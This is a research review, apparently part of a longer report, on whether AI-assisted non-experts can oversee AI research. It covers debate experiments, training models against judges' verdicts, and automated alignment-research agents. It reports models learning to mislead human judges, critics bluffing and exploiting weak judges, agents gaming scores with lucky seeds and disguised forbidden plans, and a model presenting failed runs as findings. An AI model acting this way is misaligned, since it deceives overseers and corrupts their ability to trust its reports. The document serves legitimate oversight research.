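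There are only five pairs, and the two conditions held or failed together in all of them, so it isn't clear how much each condition matters. The first is easy to meet when the judge is a non-expert, because a good AI critic will nearly always know more than the judge. The second is harder, because someone who can't program can't check a critic's claim that a loop runs once too often by working through the loop.

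Even the successful judges didn't clearly improve on the critic. Their scores were within three points of the critic's, about what they would have gotten by copying its verdict. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and judges who saw further rounds of argument reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time. For checking code, one independent critique may be as useful as a whole debate and use far fewer resources. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether any of this applies to fuzzy tasks.

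### People who could not program

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two small pilots at New York University with five human judges who had no programming experience, though they had worked on Khan's story debates. Each judge saw a short Python function, an input, and two possible outputs, and had to choose the output the function would produce. They could question the AI debaters, or a single consultant with an assigned answer, and search the web.

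| Correct judgements | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| First pilot (easier code, GPT-4 Turbo) | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Second pilot (harder code, Claude 3 Opus) | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

People who couldn't program answered 35 of 40 questions about code correctly, but the transcripts weaken this as evidence for the substitution claim because the arguments for wrong answers were often easy to reject. One function counted the sentences in a text that begin with the word "I", and the input was "Hello world". The consultant had to argue that the answer was 1. When the judge pressed for a reason, it appealed to the function's "abstract" and "metaphorical" reading of how sentences begin, which a judge could reject without knowing Python. In another case, a debater admitted that its own answer was implausible. The gap in skill wasn't always present, since one judge solved a question by working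 through the function by hand.

Both mistakes in the first pilot's debates concerned the same function. It looks like the standard routine for writing a number in another base, but it subtracts where that routine divides. Given 8 and base 3, it produces 222 instead of 22. A person who relied on the resemblance would get the output wrong, though a programmer who traced the lines would find the difference in a minute.

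The team made the second pilot harder because judges had seen through every consultant in the first. But Claude 3 Opus then refused to help if the instructions hinted at misleading anyone, so the researchers removed those instructions and gave the dishonest side a doctored step-by-step trace of the code. On easy questions the model still refused or switched sides. On hard ones it argued for the wrong answer more readily, but the honest side also made many more mistakes. The researchers then dropped the project in that form.

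The researchers don't count this as a negative result for debate, and they are right not to. An opponent is useful for exposing a persuasive liar, and they never produced one. With 20 judgements on each side, the gap between 16 and 19 correct could also easily be chance. But without a persuasive liar in the experiment, the high scores can't show that non-programmers would hold out against a competent one.

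The judges' methods are more informative than the totals. They looked for contradictions and evasions. One judge believed a consultant mainly because it gave the same evidence however the question was phrased. The judge was right that time, but a consistent liar would have passed the same test. The judges hardly used the search box, and in several searches they typed only the name of a variable, not realising that the programmer had made it up. The researchers worried that a debater whose claims nobody looks up could invent rules for Python and stick to them. A commenter suggested asking both AI systems what to search for. That might work, but GPT-4's lists of things to look up didn't help the freelancers in Recchia's experiment.

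### Ten little-known discoveries

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported the largest of these experiments with human judges, with 507 people. It covered ten developments in science and technology, including mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules), quantum computers and 3D-printed organs. For each topic, the researchers wrote ten pairs of specific statements, each with one true and one false. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in the pair over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn.

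Participants first chose between two general statements about the topic, for example that people have built working supersonic aircraft or that they have not. They then chose between the two specific statements, read the debate, and chose again. They were not allowed to look anything up.

In the aircraft example, the true specific statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one was that it paid for exploratory research and gave up. The first debater cited Concorde, the supersonic airliner that entered service in 1976. The second replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. The dispute depends on whether Concorde flew, which anyone with a search engine could check in seconds. Like an untrained overseer, these judges lack knowledge, but often they are missing only one fact, which they could use without learning a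 new skill.

| | People or panels | Right before (%) | Right after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| – true general belief | 47 | 61.7 | 70.2 |
| – false general belief | 45 | 20.0 | 44.4 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6 | 58.4 |
| Panels of three, majority vote | 72 | 43.1 | 62.5 |
| Panels of three, votes weighted by confidence | 72 | 45.8 | 65.3 |

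The main result, a rise from 41.3% to 57.6%, is statistically significant (p = 0.028). It comes from only 92 of the 507 participants, as the others took part in different versions of the experiment.

Guessing would score 50%, so the debate took people from below chance to slightly above it. If 92 people had guessed, they would have matched or beaten the final score about 9% of the time. The data show that people improved, but don't clearly show that they ended up better than chance.

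The low start is partly due to the design. The researchers wrote each false statement to fit the false general belief, so a person who thinks supersonic aircraft never worked will naturally choose the wrong history of American policy. They wanted about half of the judges to hold the false belief, and when one group was too large they removed some of its members at random. A different mix would have given a different average. Chance also lowered the debate group's start. People in the consultancy condition answered the same kind of question before reading anything and started ten points higher.

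The improvement in debate was still real. If unsure people had just guessed again, those who started out right would have switched as often as those who started out wrong. But 19 of the 54 people who were wrong changed to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who were right changed to the wrong one. In consultancy, the two rates were almost the same, at 16 of 39 and 18 of 41. Having an opponent seems to have helped people tell good reasons for changing their minds from bad ones. Consultancy also raised average confidence from 57% to 73%, more than debate did, without improving overall accuracy.

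The people with the false general belief improved a lot, but after the debate they were still right only 44% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. Of all the judges, they most resemble an overseer with a mistaken picture of the field.

Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a related statement after the debate, to see whether they had learned something general. These people scored 58.4%, which is again not significantly better than chance (p = 1.0 after correction for the number of tests). The researchers suggest that the benefit carries over, because the score is close to the 57.6% on the debated question. But the uncertainty on that comparison ranges from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the result is consistent with complete carry-over or none.

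No experts took part, so we don't know how much debate narrowed the gap between non-experts and experts. If experts would have answered every question correctly, debate closed (57.6 − 41.3) / (100 − 41.3), or about 28%, of the gap, compared with at least 70% in Khan's debates about stories. Measured from the 50% expected from guessing, instead of the group's unlucky start of 41.3%, the share would be about 15%.

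Specialists might not have agreed with the answer key, either. The researchers drew the true statements from reliable sources but had no domain experts verify them. One of the general statements they counted as true is that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs. A biologist could reasonably object that printing living tissue isn't the same as printing an organ, and the researchers would then have put the biologist in the group with the false belief.

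### Claims people already have views on

An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), found a smaller gain. It asked 68 people to judge statements about COVID-19, on topics such as how well homemade masks block the virus. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical of them. The debaters, copies of GPT-4o, could cite scientific sources, and judges could question the debaters. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies.

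These judges' accuracy was well above chance at the start and higher by the end, and debate helped sceptics about as much as it helped the other judges. Consultancy did serious harm, as only 49% of judges who had the right answer kept it when a consultant argued against it.

Judges' confidence was not very useful even after debates. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the truth, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, while answering "50%" every time would score 0.25.

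In Carro's experiment, people's confidence gave some indication of whether they were right. Of the judgements that the researchers pooled for this analysis, 61% were right. Among the 28% that people were at least 85% sure of, 75% were right. If a company had accepted those and sent the rest to trained overseers, it would have saved very little expert time. The overseers would have read 72 of every 100 cases and seen about 82% of the mistakes, compared with 72% if those cases had been chosen at random.

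The Claude debaters in these science debates also didn't try every trick to persuade judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested debates in which one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case. The 369 judges had to solve detective stories they hadn't read. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 points toward the side that used them, whether or not it was right, which is about half the gain that Carro's participants got from debate. Speaking order mattered more than the tricks, as judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

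The team kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates may be less vulnerable. But a system that learns to win debates would similarly select tactics that work. Jargon seems especially hard for a lay judge to discount in a technical subject, where some of it is necessary.

### Panels of judges

One remedy for unreliable single judges is to use several. The highest human score in Carro's experiment, 65.3%, came from simulated panels of three, with votes weighted by confidence. The researchers combined the answers of people who had separately read the same debate and calculated how each panel would have voted.

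Most of the gain is what arithmetic predicts. Across the three groups that supplied the votes, individuals were right about 59% of the time after a debate. If their mistakes were independent, a majority of three would be right with probability

0.59³ + 3 × 0.59² × 0.41 ≈ 0.63

and simple majority voting in fact scored 62.5%. Weighting by confidence changed the outcome for the better in a net two panels out of 72. On the same assumption, reaching 90% would take a panel of about 50 people.

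Majority voting helps only if the voters tend to be right. Panels in which most members started with the true general belief reached 83% accuracy by majority vote, while those in which most started with the false one reached 42%. Adding more people with the same false belief would probably make the less accurate panels worse. The overall figure of 62.5% is the average of the two, because there were 36 panels of each kind. A company hiring lay judges of alignment research wouldn't know which kind of panel it had, and on technical questions that most people misunderstand, most members would usually start with the false belief.

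Group discussion didn't improve accuracy. Another 127 participants discussed the debate in small online groups for up to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% afterwards, but their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. Discussion with two AI models gave similar results, with a slightly larger gain in accuracy that could be due to chance.

When a panel of three AI judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, had to agree on an answer, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. When agreement was optional, a copy that alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a copy that alone had the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in seven-judge panels that mixed models from different companies, but those judges also had different invented personalities, which may explain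 part of the gain.

### What the AI would have answered

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is a viable path toward human oversight but that it may not help weaker AI judges. Their title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, is worded more strongly.

Comparing the AI judges with people isn't fair, because the AI judges mostly knew the answers already. The five commercial models scored between 85% and 93% before reading any debate, which left little to correct. The researchers therefore instructed some of them to hold a false general belief, but to change their minds if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that kept its answer may just have been following the instruction to hold that belief. In this setup, Gemini 2.5 Pro started from a false belief in half of its runs and improved from 50.3% to 60.1%, a smaller gain than people made but a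 higher final score. Claude Sonnet 4 didn't improve, and small open models often got worse.

The models' accuracy without a debate is the important number for the substitution claim. The researchers don't report how well Claude Opus 4.5 answered the questions on its own, but it is stronger than Claude Sonnet 4, which got 85% right, and Gemini 3 Flash, which got 93%. A participant who accepted either weaker model's answers would have scored far higher than the people who read a debate, and higher than the panels too. Debate made people more accurate than they were unaided, but left them about 30 points below what they could reasonably have scored by deferring to a model.

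Debate could still be worth using despite that drawback, because it is meant for AI systems that may lie. But in this experiment, judges were right 58% of the time with debate, compared with 49% with a dishonest adviser, on questions that often depended on a single fact. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the simplicity of their task limits what it can show about the complex work where oversight matters most.

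## Training models against the judge's verdicts

In nearly all of these experiments, the judges' decisions did not change the AI systems. That may not hold for an overseer of automated research. If a company rewards its AI system for work the overseer approves, the system will change, and the overseer will soon be judging work that differs from the work used to measure their accuracy.

Training a model against the judge's verdicts favours whatever the judge approves, including errors the judge misses, because they earn the same reward as correct work.

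In a hypothetical example, an AI system answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong. The judge approves every right answer and catches 80% of the errors, so it also approves 60 wrong answers. Training then discourages the 240 wrong answers that the judge rejected. Suppose the system replaces 120 of those with right answers and 80 with errors of the kind the judge overlooks, and keeps making the other 40.

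| Out of 1,000 answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 700 | 820 |
| Wrong, and the judge notices | 240 | 40 |
| Wrong, and the judge doesn't notice | 60 | 140 |
| Total the judge approves | 760 | 960 |
| Share of errors the judge catches | 80% | 22% |

The judge is as skilled as before and would still reject every answer they rejected the first time. They now catch only 22% of errors because most of the surviving errors are ones they overlook, and more than twice as many errors get through. Approval rose by 20 percentage points but accuracy rose by only 12, so anyone watching the approval rate would overestimate how much the training had helped.

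The catch rate can fall even when training succeeds. If the system had replaced all 240 rejected answers with right ones, the training would have been a great success, but the judge would catch none of the 60 remaining errors. The outcome depends on whether the system can win approval more easily by giving right answers or by giving wrong answers that look right.

### Approval without accuracy

The best-known experiment on this with human judges is Wen, Zhong and colleagues' *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was then the most popular way to turn a language model into an assistant. The researchers trained small models to answer QuALITY questions with a supporting argument and to write short programs.

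Using human judges throughout training would have cost too much, so automated substitutes supplied the reward. For the stories, one substitute imitated the ratings of judges from Khan's experiment, and another imitated the public's preferences on a website that compares chatbots. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

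People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The 35 readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per question and could look at the story. The ten programmers, all students with experience in the language, had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

| | Stories, judges' ratings | Stories, public preferences | Programs |
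|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Mistaken verdicts (%) | 42.9 → 58.5 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted (%) | 41.0 → 65.1 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

True correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, people's judgments ended up less accurate than chance. The readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the errors. After training, wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more convincing evidence, some of it invented. Wrong programs were harder to read and tended to pass the tests evaluators thought of.

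However, much of this may be the result of mistakes in the experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut the stories to about a tenth of their average length. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The stand-in judges never saw the story. Since neither the model nor its judge could usually find the answer, training could teach the model little except how to sound right.

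Chandna and colleagues reran the version with public preferences, using full stories, a newer model, and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task) disappeared. It didn't return when they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, although the model then learned very little. The original result therefore seems fragile. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or the training on programs, where the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they do dispute that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

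So the 2024 figures are poor evidence of how much a typical chat assistant misleads people. But a non-expert judging alignment research is in much the same position as the stand-in judges, and may also reward arguments almost entirely for how they sound.

AI judges have the same weakness. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found that training a model against its own verdicts, without a reference answer, made its answers more convincing but not more correct.

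### Adding a critic to the training

Irving and colleagues originally proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, by rewarding whichever debater the judge picks as the winner. If one debater exploits a weakness in the judge, the other has a reason to expose it. Most later experiments left out the training, including the one in which Khan's team found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate.

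In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first clear gain in a judge's accuracy from training debaters. The judge was a model. The researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the experiment couldn't show whether models learn to give better answers through debate.

Two years later, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested that at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. The judge was again a model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the task was competition mathematics. In the standard version, a model with more potential wrote a solution and earned a reward if the judge approved it. In the debate version, another copy of that model first criticised the solution. The judge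 then voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

Without a critic, accuracy rose and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. Before training was a third complete, about 90% of solutions contained text written as if it were an assessment by the judge or a critic. The judge's own written checks became superficial and shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy remained near its peak.

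The peak itself was only slightly higher, at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without. Training on the right answers, which gives a rough ceiling, reached 77.3%. Debate therefore closed a bit less than half of the remaining gap:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 45%

Kenton and colleagues consider the stable accuracy more important than the extra two points, and this seems right. In most alignment research, nobody knows the right answers, so researchers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

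The result also offers some support for oversight by weaker judges. The judge could solve only 66.7% of the problems on its own, but its verdicts helped train a solver that did better. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, training overcame the instruction and accuracy peaked at about the same level. They suspect that solving the problem properly was the easier way to win. They call this a relatively mild test, and a system with a learned tendency to deceive might behave differently.

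### When the critic exploits the judge

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs its critiques grew much longer, and it soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer solved this, but also kept the critic from fully explaining subtle errors. Telling it to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because a critic that conceded lost its reward. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some way.

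They also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. This is the closest their experiment comes to a non-expert judge. Training exploited this judge faster than the normal one, and the critic often bluffed by inventing quotations or claiming that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level the normal judge reached with one critique. More debate can apparently make up for some of a judge's weakness, although the solver's replies also became more aggressive.

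A weak judge may limit how much a good assistant can help. In a further test, a critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when the researchers rewarded it for classifications that were correct when checked against the known answers. It improved only slowly when they rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts were too noisy.

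Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and exploitation of the judge got worse during training. Kenton and colleagues, who contrast these results with their own, think the difference may be partly because Wells's team used easier problems. The starting model had already nearly mastered both solving and judging them, so Wells's team restricted its reasoning.

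Someone who only wants a better solver could tolerate that, but it is much less acceptable for an overseer, who has to decide whether a particular result is sound and would get less reliable verdicts from a process that seemed to be working.

It isn't clear that the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary tests that a fixed critic did no better than no critic. But they cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who imitated training by selecting the best of many attempts and found that critiques helped but that optimising the critic added little.

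### Which mistakes do the damage

A training signal can go wrong by rewarding bad answers or by failing to reward good ones. Elasky and colleagues argue that the first mistake is worse, because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable. They didn't train any models, but they measured both kinds of mistake using models as judges. In the three debater-judge pairs where debate helped, it lowered the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 percentage points and left its rate of rejecting right answers about the same.

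This is what a training signal needs, at least on code and logic puzzles. Still, rejecting correct answers is harmless only if the rejections are fairly random. A judge who consistently rejects one kind of sound work, perhaps because it looks unfamiliar, will train the AI system to stop producing it.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, their updated account, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added a mathematics task and wrote that debate helps if the judge's ability is above a threshold. The number of pairs is small, and a threshold for AI judges on mathematics can't be translated into years of human training. But if human judges also have a threshold, a company would need to know whether its non-experts were above it before training models on their verdicts.

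In a theoretical paper summarised by Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue that if a judge errs systematically, a dishonest debater could win by steering the debate towards those errors. Their argument concerns judges in general and doesn't rest on experiments with people or models. They suggest using juries whose members are varied enough not to share the same biases.

Carro's experiment with 507 people can't show how well human judges would resist such steering, because the researchers assigned the debaters fixed statements. They acknowledge that their results concern average cases rather than the worst claims a debater could find. Training pushes a debater closer to those worst claims.

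### Experts have blind spots too

Experts can be misled too. Liu and colleagues cite research in which trained judges showed several of the usual biases and made errors in statistical reasoning. The experienced programmers in the 2024 experiment could run the code, yet they accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. Wen and colleagues say they didn't study how the result changes with more or less capable evaluators, and none of the 2026 training experiments used human judges, so there is no direct measurement of how much better experts would do.

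The invented example shows why their accuracy on a fixed set of answers can't settle this. Suppose a trained overseer catches 95% of the original 300 errors, so only 15 get through, a quarter as many as with the first judge. If training again turns a third of the rejected answers into errors that the judge overlooks, 110 get through:

15 + 285 / 3 = 110

With the first judge it was 140. The overseer's fourfold advantage has almost gone.

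That is probably too pessimistic, since errors that can fool an expert should be harder to find through training. If only a tenth of the rejected answers became such errors, about 44 would get through, less than a third as many as with the first judge. So the value of expertise during training depends largely on how hard it is to find errors the expert would miss, and nobody has measured that for alignment research.

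A more defensible way to use trained overseers is to have them check a random sample of the answers that non-experts approved. The company would still train on the non-experts' verdicts, but not on the results of these checks. In the example, 200 approved answers would contain about 16 errors before training and 29 afterwards. An overseer who could recognise those errors would have good reason to suspect that something had gone wrong, whereas the original judge would find no errors, having already approved all 200 answers.

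Such checks would need far fewer experts than judging everything, but adding more non-experts with the same blind spots can't replace those experts. The checks also lose their value if the company rewards the system for passing them or reruns the training until a version passes.

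## Automated researchers scored by benchmarks and by experts

Some research can be judged by a score, without anyone having to read it. Both of Anthropic's 2026 experiments with automated alignment researchers used problems of this kind. AI agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and kept whatever raised the score. If all alignment research worked like this, it would be almost trivially true that AI-assisted non-experts can replace trained overseers, because comparing a score of 0.97 with one of 0.23 takes no expertise.

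### A problem with a single number

The April experiment concerned weak-to-strong supervision, which means using a weaker model to train a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for future AI systems whose work people can't check. In the main task, the models had to pick the better of two chatbot replies. A teacher model with half a billion parameters labelled the examples, and a student model with four billion learned from those imperfect labels. The research problem was to find a training method that makes the student much better than its teacher.

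Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student taught by the teacher − teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − teacher)

In a made-up example, the teacher scores 60% and the student would score 80% if it learned from correct answers. A student that reaches 70% with the teacher's labels has a PGR of 0.5. PGR is the share of the gap closed, applied to models instead of people.

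Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing findings on a forum, and reached 0.97. In the invented example, the student would score about 65% with the researchers' best result and just over 79% with the agents'. The agents' 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

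The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because the two researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more working hours. The agents could also submit as many solutions as they liked to the server that calculated the PGR. They never saw the correct answers, but anyone who tries hundreds of variations and sees each score will eventually find some that do well partly by luck. Some agents deliberately exploited this by rerunning a method with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of training) and keeping the best result.

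As a better test, Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to new data in mathematics and programming, adjusting the settings but not the methods themselves. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, still twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on programming, because it relied on the student's own initial predictions, which were much poorer there.

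The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It improved the score by half a point, which could easily be noise. They suspect the gain was small because they used a simple way of getting the larger model's opinions. They also think the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with. Anthropic's summary describes the method they tested as the agents' most effective, but the technical account identifies it as one that had reached a PGR of 0.78, so the method that reached 0.97 may never have been tested in production.

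### When running the code counts as cheating

The agents found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On the programming task, where the student had to predict whether code was correct, an agent ran the code against some tests and read off the result. Another trick was to work out which solutions came from the same AI model, since some models wrote more correct code than others.

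Wen and colleagues had tried to prevent such shortcuts, for instance by balancing correct and incorrect code at every level of difficulty so that difficulty alone wouldn't indicate whether code was correct. They caught and disqualified the cheating entries, and used the chat task for the main experiment because it was harder to game. Limiting the number of submissions helped only if the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents chose their submissions more carefully.

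You need some understanding of the problem to see why running the code is cheating. The teacher stands in for people who supervise work they can't check, so a method that checks the work directly is useless in the situation the experiment is meant to represent. But running the code would look sensible to most people, and the student's answers really were correct, so a non-expert who read only the score would have recorded a great success.

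An AI assistant could explain this in two sentences, if it brought it up or the non-expert thought to ask. The experiment didn't test whether either would happen, because researchers who knew the problem well did all the checking.

### Ten failures and 28 researchers

In the August experiment, Chen and colleagues had agents reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. These included sycophancy, deception, privacy violations and compliance with jailbreaks, and each kind had three to five public benchmarks. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one kind at a time for up to 48 hours, and they trained a model with each method they proposed for about 30 minutes on a single chip.

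The researchers measured a method's progress on each benchmark as a share of the distance from the untrained model's score to a perfect score. They combined these shares with a geometric mean. A method that covers 40% of the distance on one benchmark and 10% on another scores 20% (the square root of 0.4 × 0.1), whereas an ordinary average would give 25%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall. This makes it harder for an agent to win by doing very well on one benchmark and neglecting the rest.

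Three further tests checked whether the improvements were real:

- **A hidden benchmark.** The agents never saw it and didn't know it existed. The top method beat the untrained model on it for all ten failures.
- **Simulated conversations.** In Petri, an automated auditing tool, one AI system invents situations meant to provoke the misbehaviour and scores how badly the model behaves. The chosen methods did better than no training for almost every failure and conversation length.
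- **Larger models.** The improvements on the hidden benchmark persisted in models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size.

When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over. The score was therefore trustworthy partly because the researchers had chosen varied benchmarks.

For comparison, 28 people were asked to propose methods. Each had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had published a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours each and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

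The agents' result is less impressive than it sounds, because they saw a score after every attempt, whereas the human researchers couldn't test an idea and improve it. The human researchers also had only about four ideas for each failure, against roughly 150 scored methods from the agents, and the best of 150 noisy scores will overstate how good that method is. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check that the model's general abilities hadn't suffered. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison.

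*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Agents tried to match a finished training technique, developed by humans, from a paper the models had never seen. Their best efforts achieved at most 15% of the technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one technique, and it wasn't alignment research, but the result is consistent with the earlier one. Agents with a score to improve can beat an expert's first draft and still fall far short of what experts produce when they have time to refine it. The article's subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", is a good reason to look at the score rather than the agent's own account of it.

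### Ten passes and ten falls

The August researchers relied heavily on AI monitors. One copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the agents' code before training and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. Another copy compared the code with the agent's written description. After the runs, a check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of them, the agent had retrained the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it had copied a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported method.

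The true number may be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cheating. The hidden benchmark is a better safeguard, since persuading a monitor isn't enough to score well on it.

All ten reported methods passed the check on general abilities, but the trained models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. No single fall was large enough to fail the check, because the test had only 200 prompts and would usually miss a fall smaller than 11 to 13 points. If rises and falls were equally likely, ten falls out of ten would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. The runs shared test prompts and some shared a starting model, so the real odds are less extreme, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

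Chen and colleagues report these falls and say the check only rules out a collapse in ability. Someone who saw only ten passes on a leaderboard wouldn't know that. Spotting the pattern takes some knowledge of statistics rather than of alignment, so an AI assistant might well help a non-expert do it.

In a last test, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 got the early version to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model, using only about 2,400 training examples. That is striking for so little data, but the agent was optimising the score on the Petri audit, which the main experiment had used as an independent test. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvement would last through a lot of further training on other tasks.

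### Decisions behind the score

Nobody without relevant training supervised either experiment, so the results are not direct evidence of how well non-experts would have done. They do show which tasks required expertise. Reading the result off a leaderboard required none, but it took considerable expertise to choose what the leaderboard should measure, recognise that an agent had gamed it, and decide whether the winning method mattered outside the experiment.

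Choosing the measure took a lot of work. Before accepting a candidate benchmark in August, the researchers read about 25 of its questions and 25 of the model's responses. They also rejected benchmarks on which the untrained model scored close to zero, because such a low score may mean that the model can't do the task rather than that it is misaligned. In the test on Claude Opus 4.8, they threw out methods that made the model more aware of being tested. A person new to the field would have had no reason to add that rule, and without it the alignment score might have been higher.

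A commenter on the LessWrong post *automated alignment runs are hard to study* suggests stating the goal as something a computer can prove, so that the score and the real aim are the same. Where a goal can be stated this way, doing so would stop an agent from gaming the score. But somebody would still have to write the goal down correctly, and nobody knows how to do that for "this model isn't deceptive".

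The other two decisions are easier to share with non-experts. Once experts have caught an agent choosing lucky seeds, they can tell non-experts to require a fresh run of every winning method and to count no result until it has worked on other data and a larger model. The August researchers built several such rules into their system after the cheating in April, and a non-expert could probably apply most of them with an AI assistant's help. But the rules cover tricks experts already know, and Wen and colleagues say their agents cheated in ways they hadn't anticipated.

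A weaker version of the substitution claim, in which a few experts set up the test and many non-experts run it, looks plausible for well-measured problems. How widely it applies depends on how many problems have a good test. Chen and colleagues expect trouble with failures that are rare or appear only in new models, because nobody has written benchmarks for them yet, and with failures that show up only after days of work. These are among the failures an overseer would most want to find.

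### Work graded by hand

Most research output is a report, a chart or a plan, and somebody has to read it to judge its quality. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI tested AI models on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing research projects, writing short research articles and studying data centres. Each model got a workspace, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help. The graders applied the standard they would apply to an employee.

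The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still consider this a failure, because a manager would have sent back every piece of work and the models may be meeting the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments worth running.

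The best example is a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the output limit for the tested models too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The same mistake could be serious in a safety experiment, because if a model reaches the limit before it can misbehave, a careless researcher might report that as good behaviour.

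The second round, in November, included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. People reading the work gave Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two had roughly the same score on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt, and struggle to identify the most important findings.

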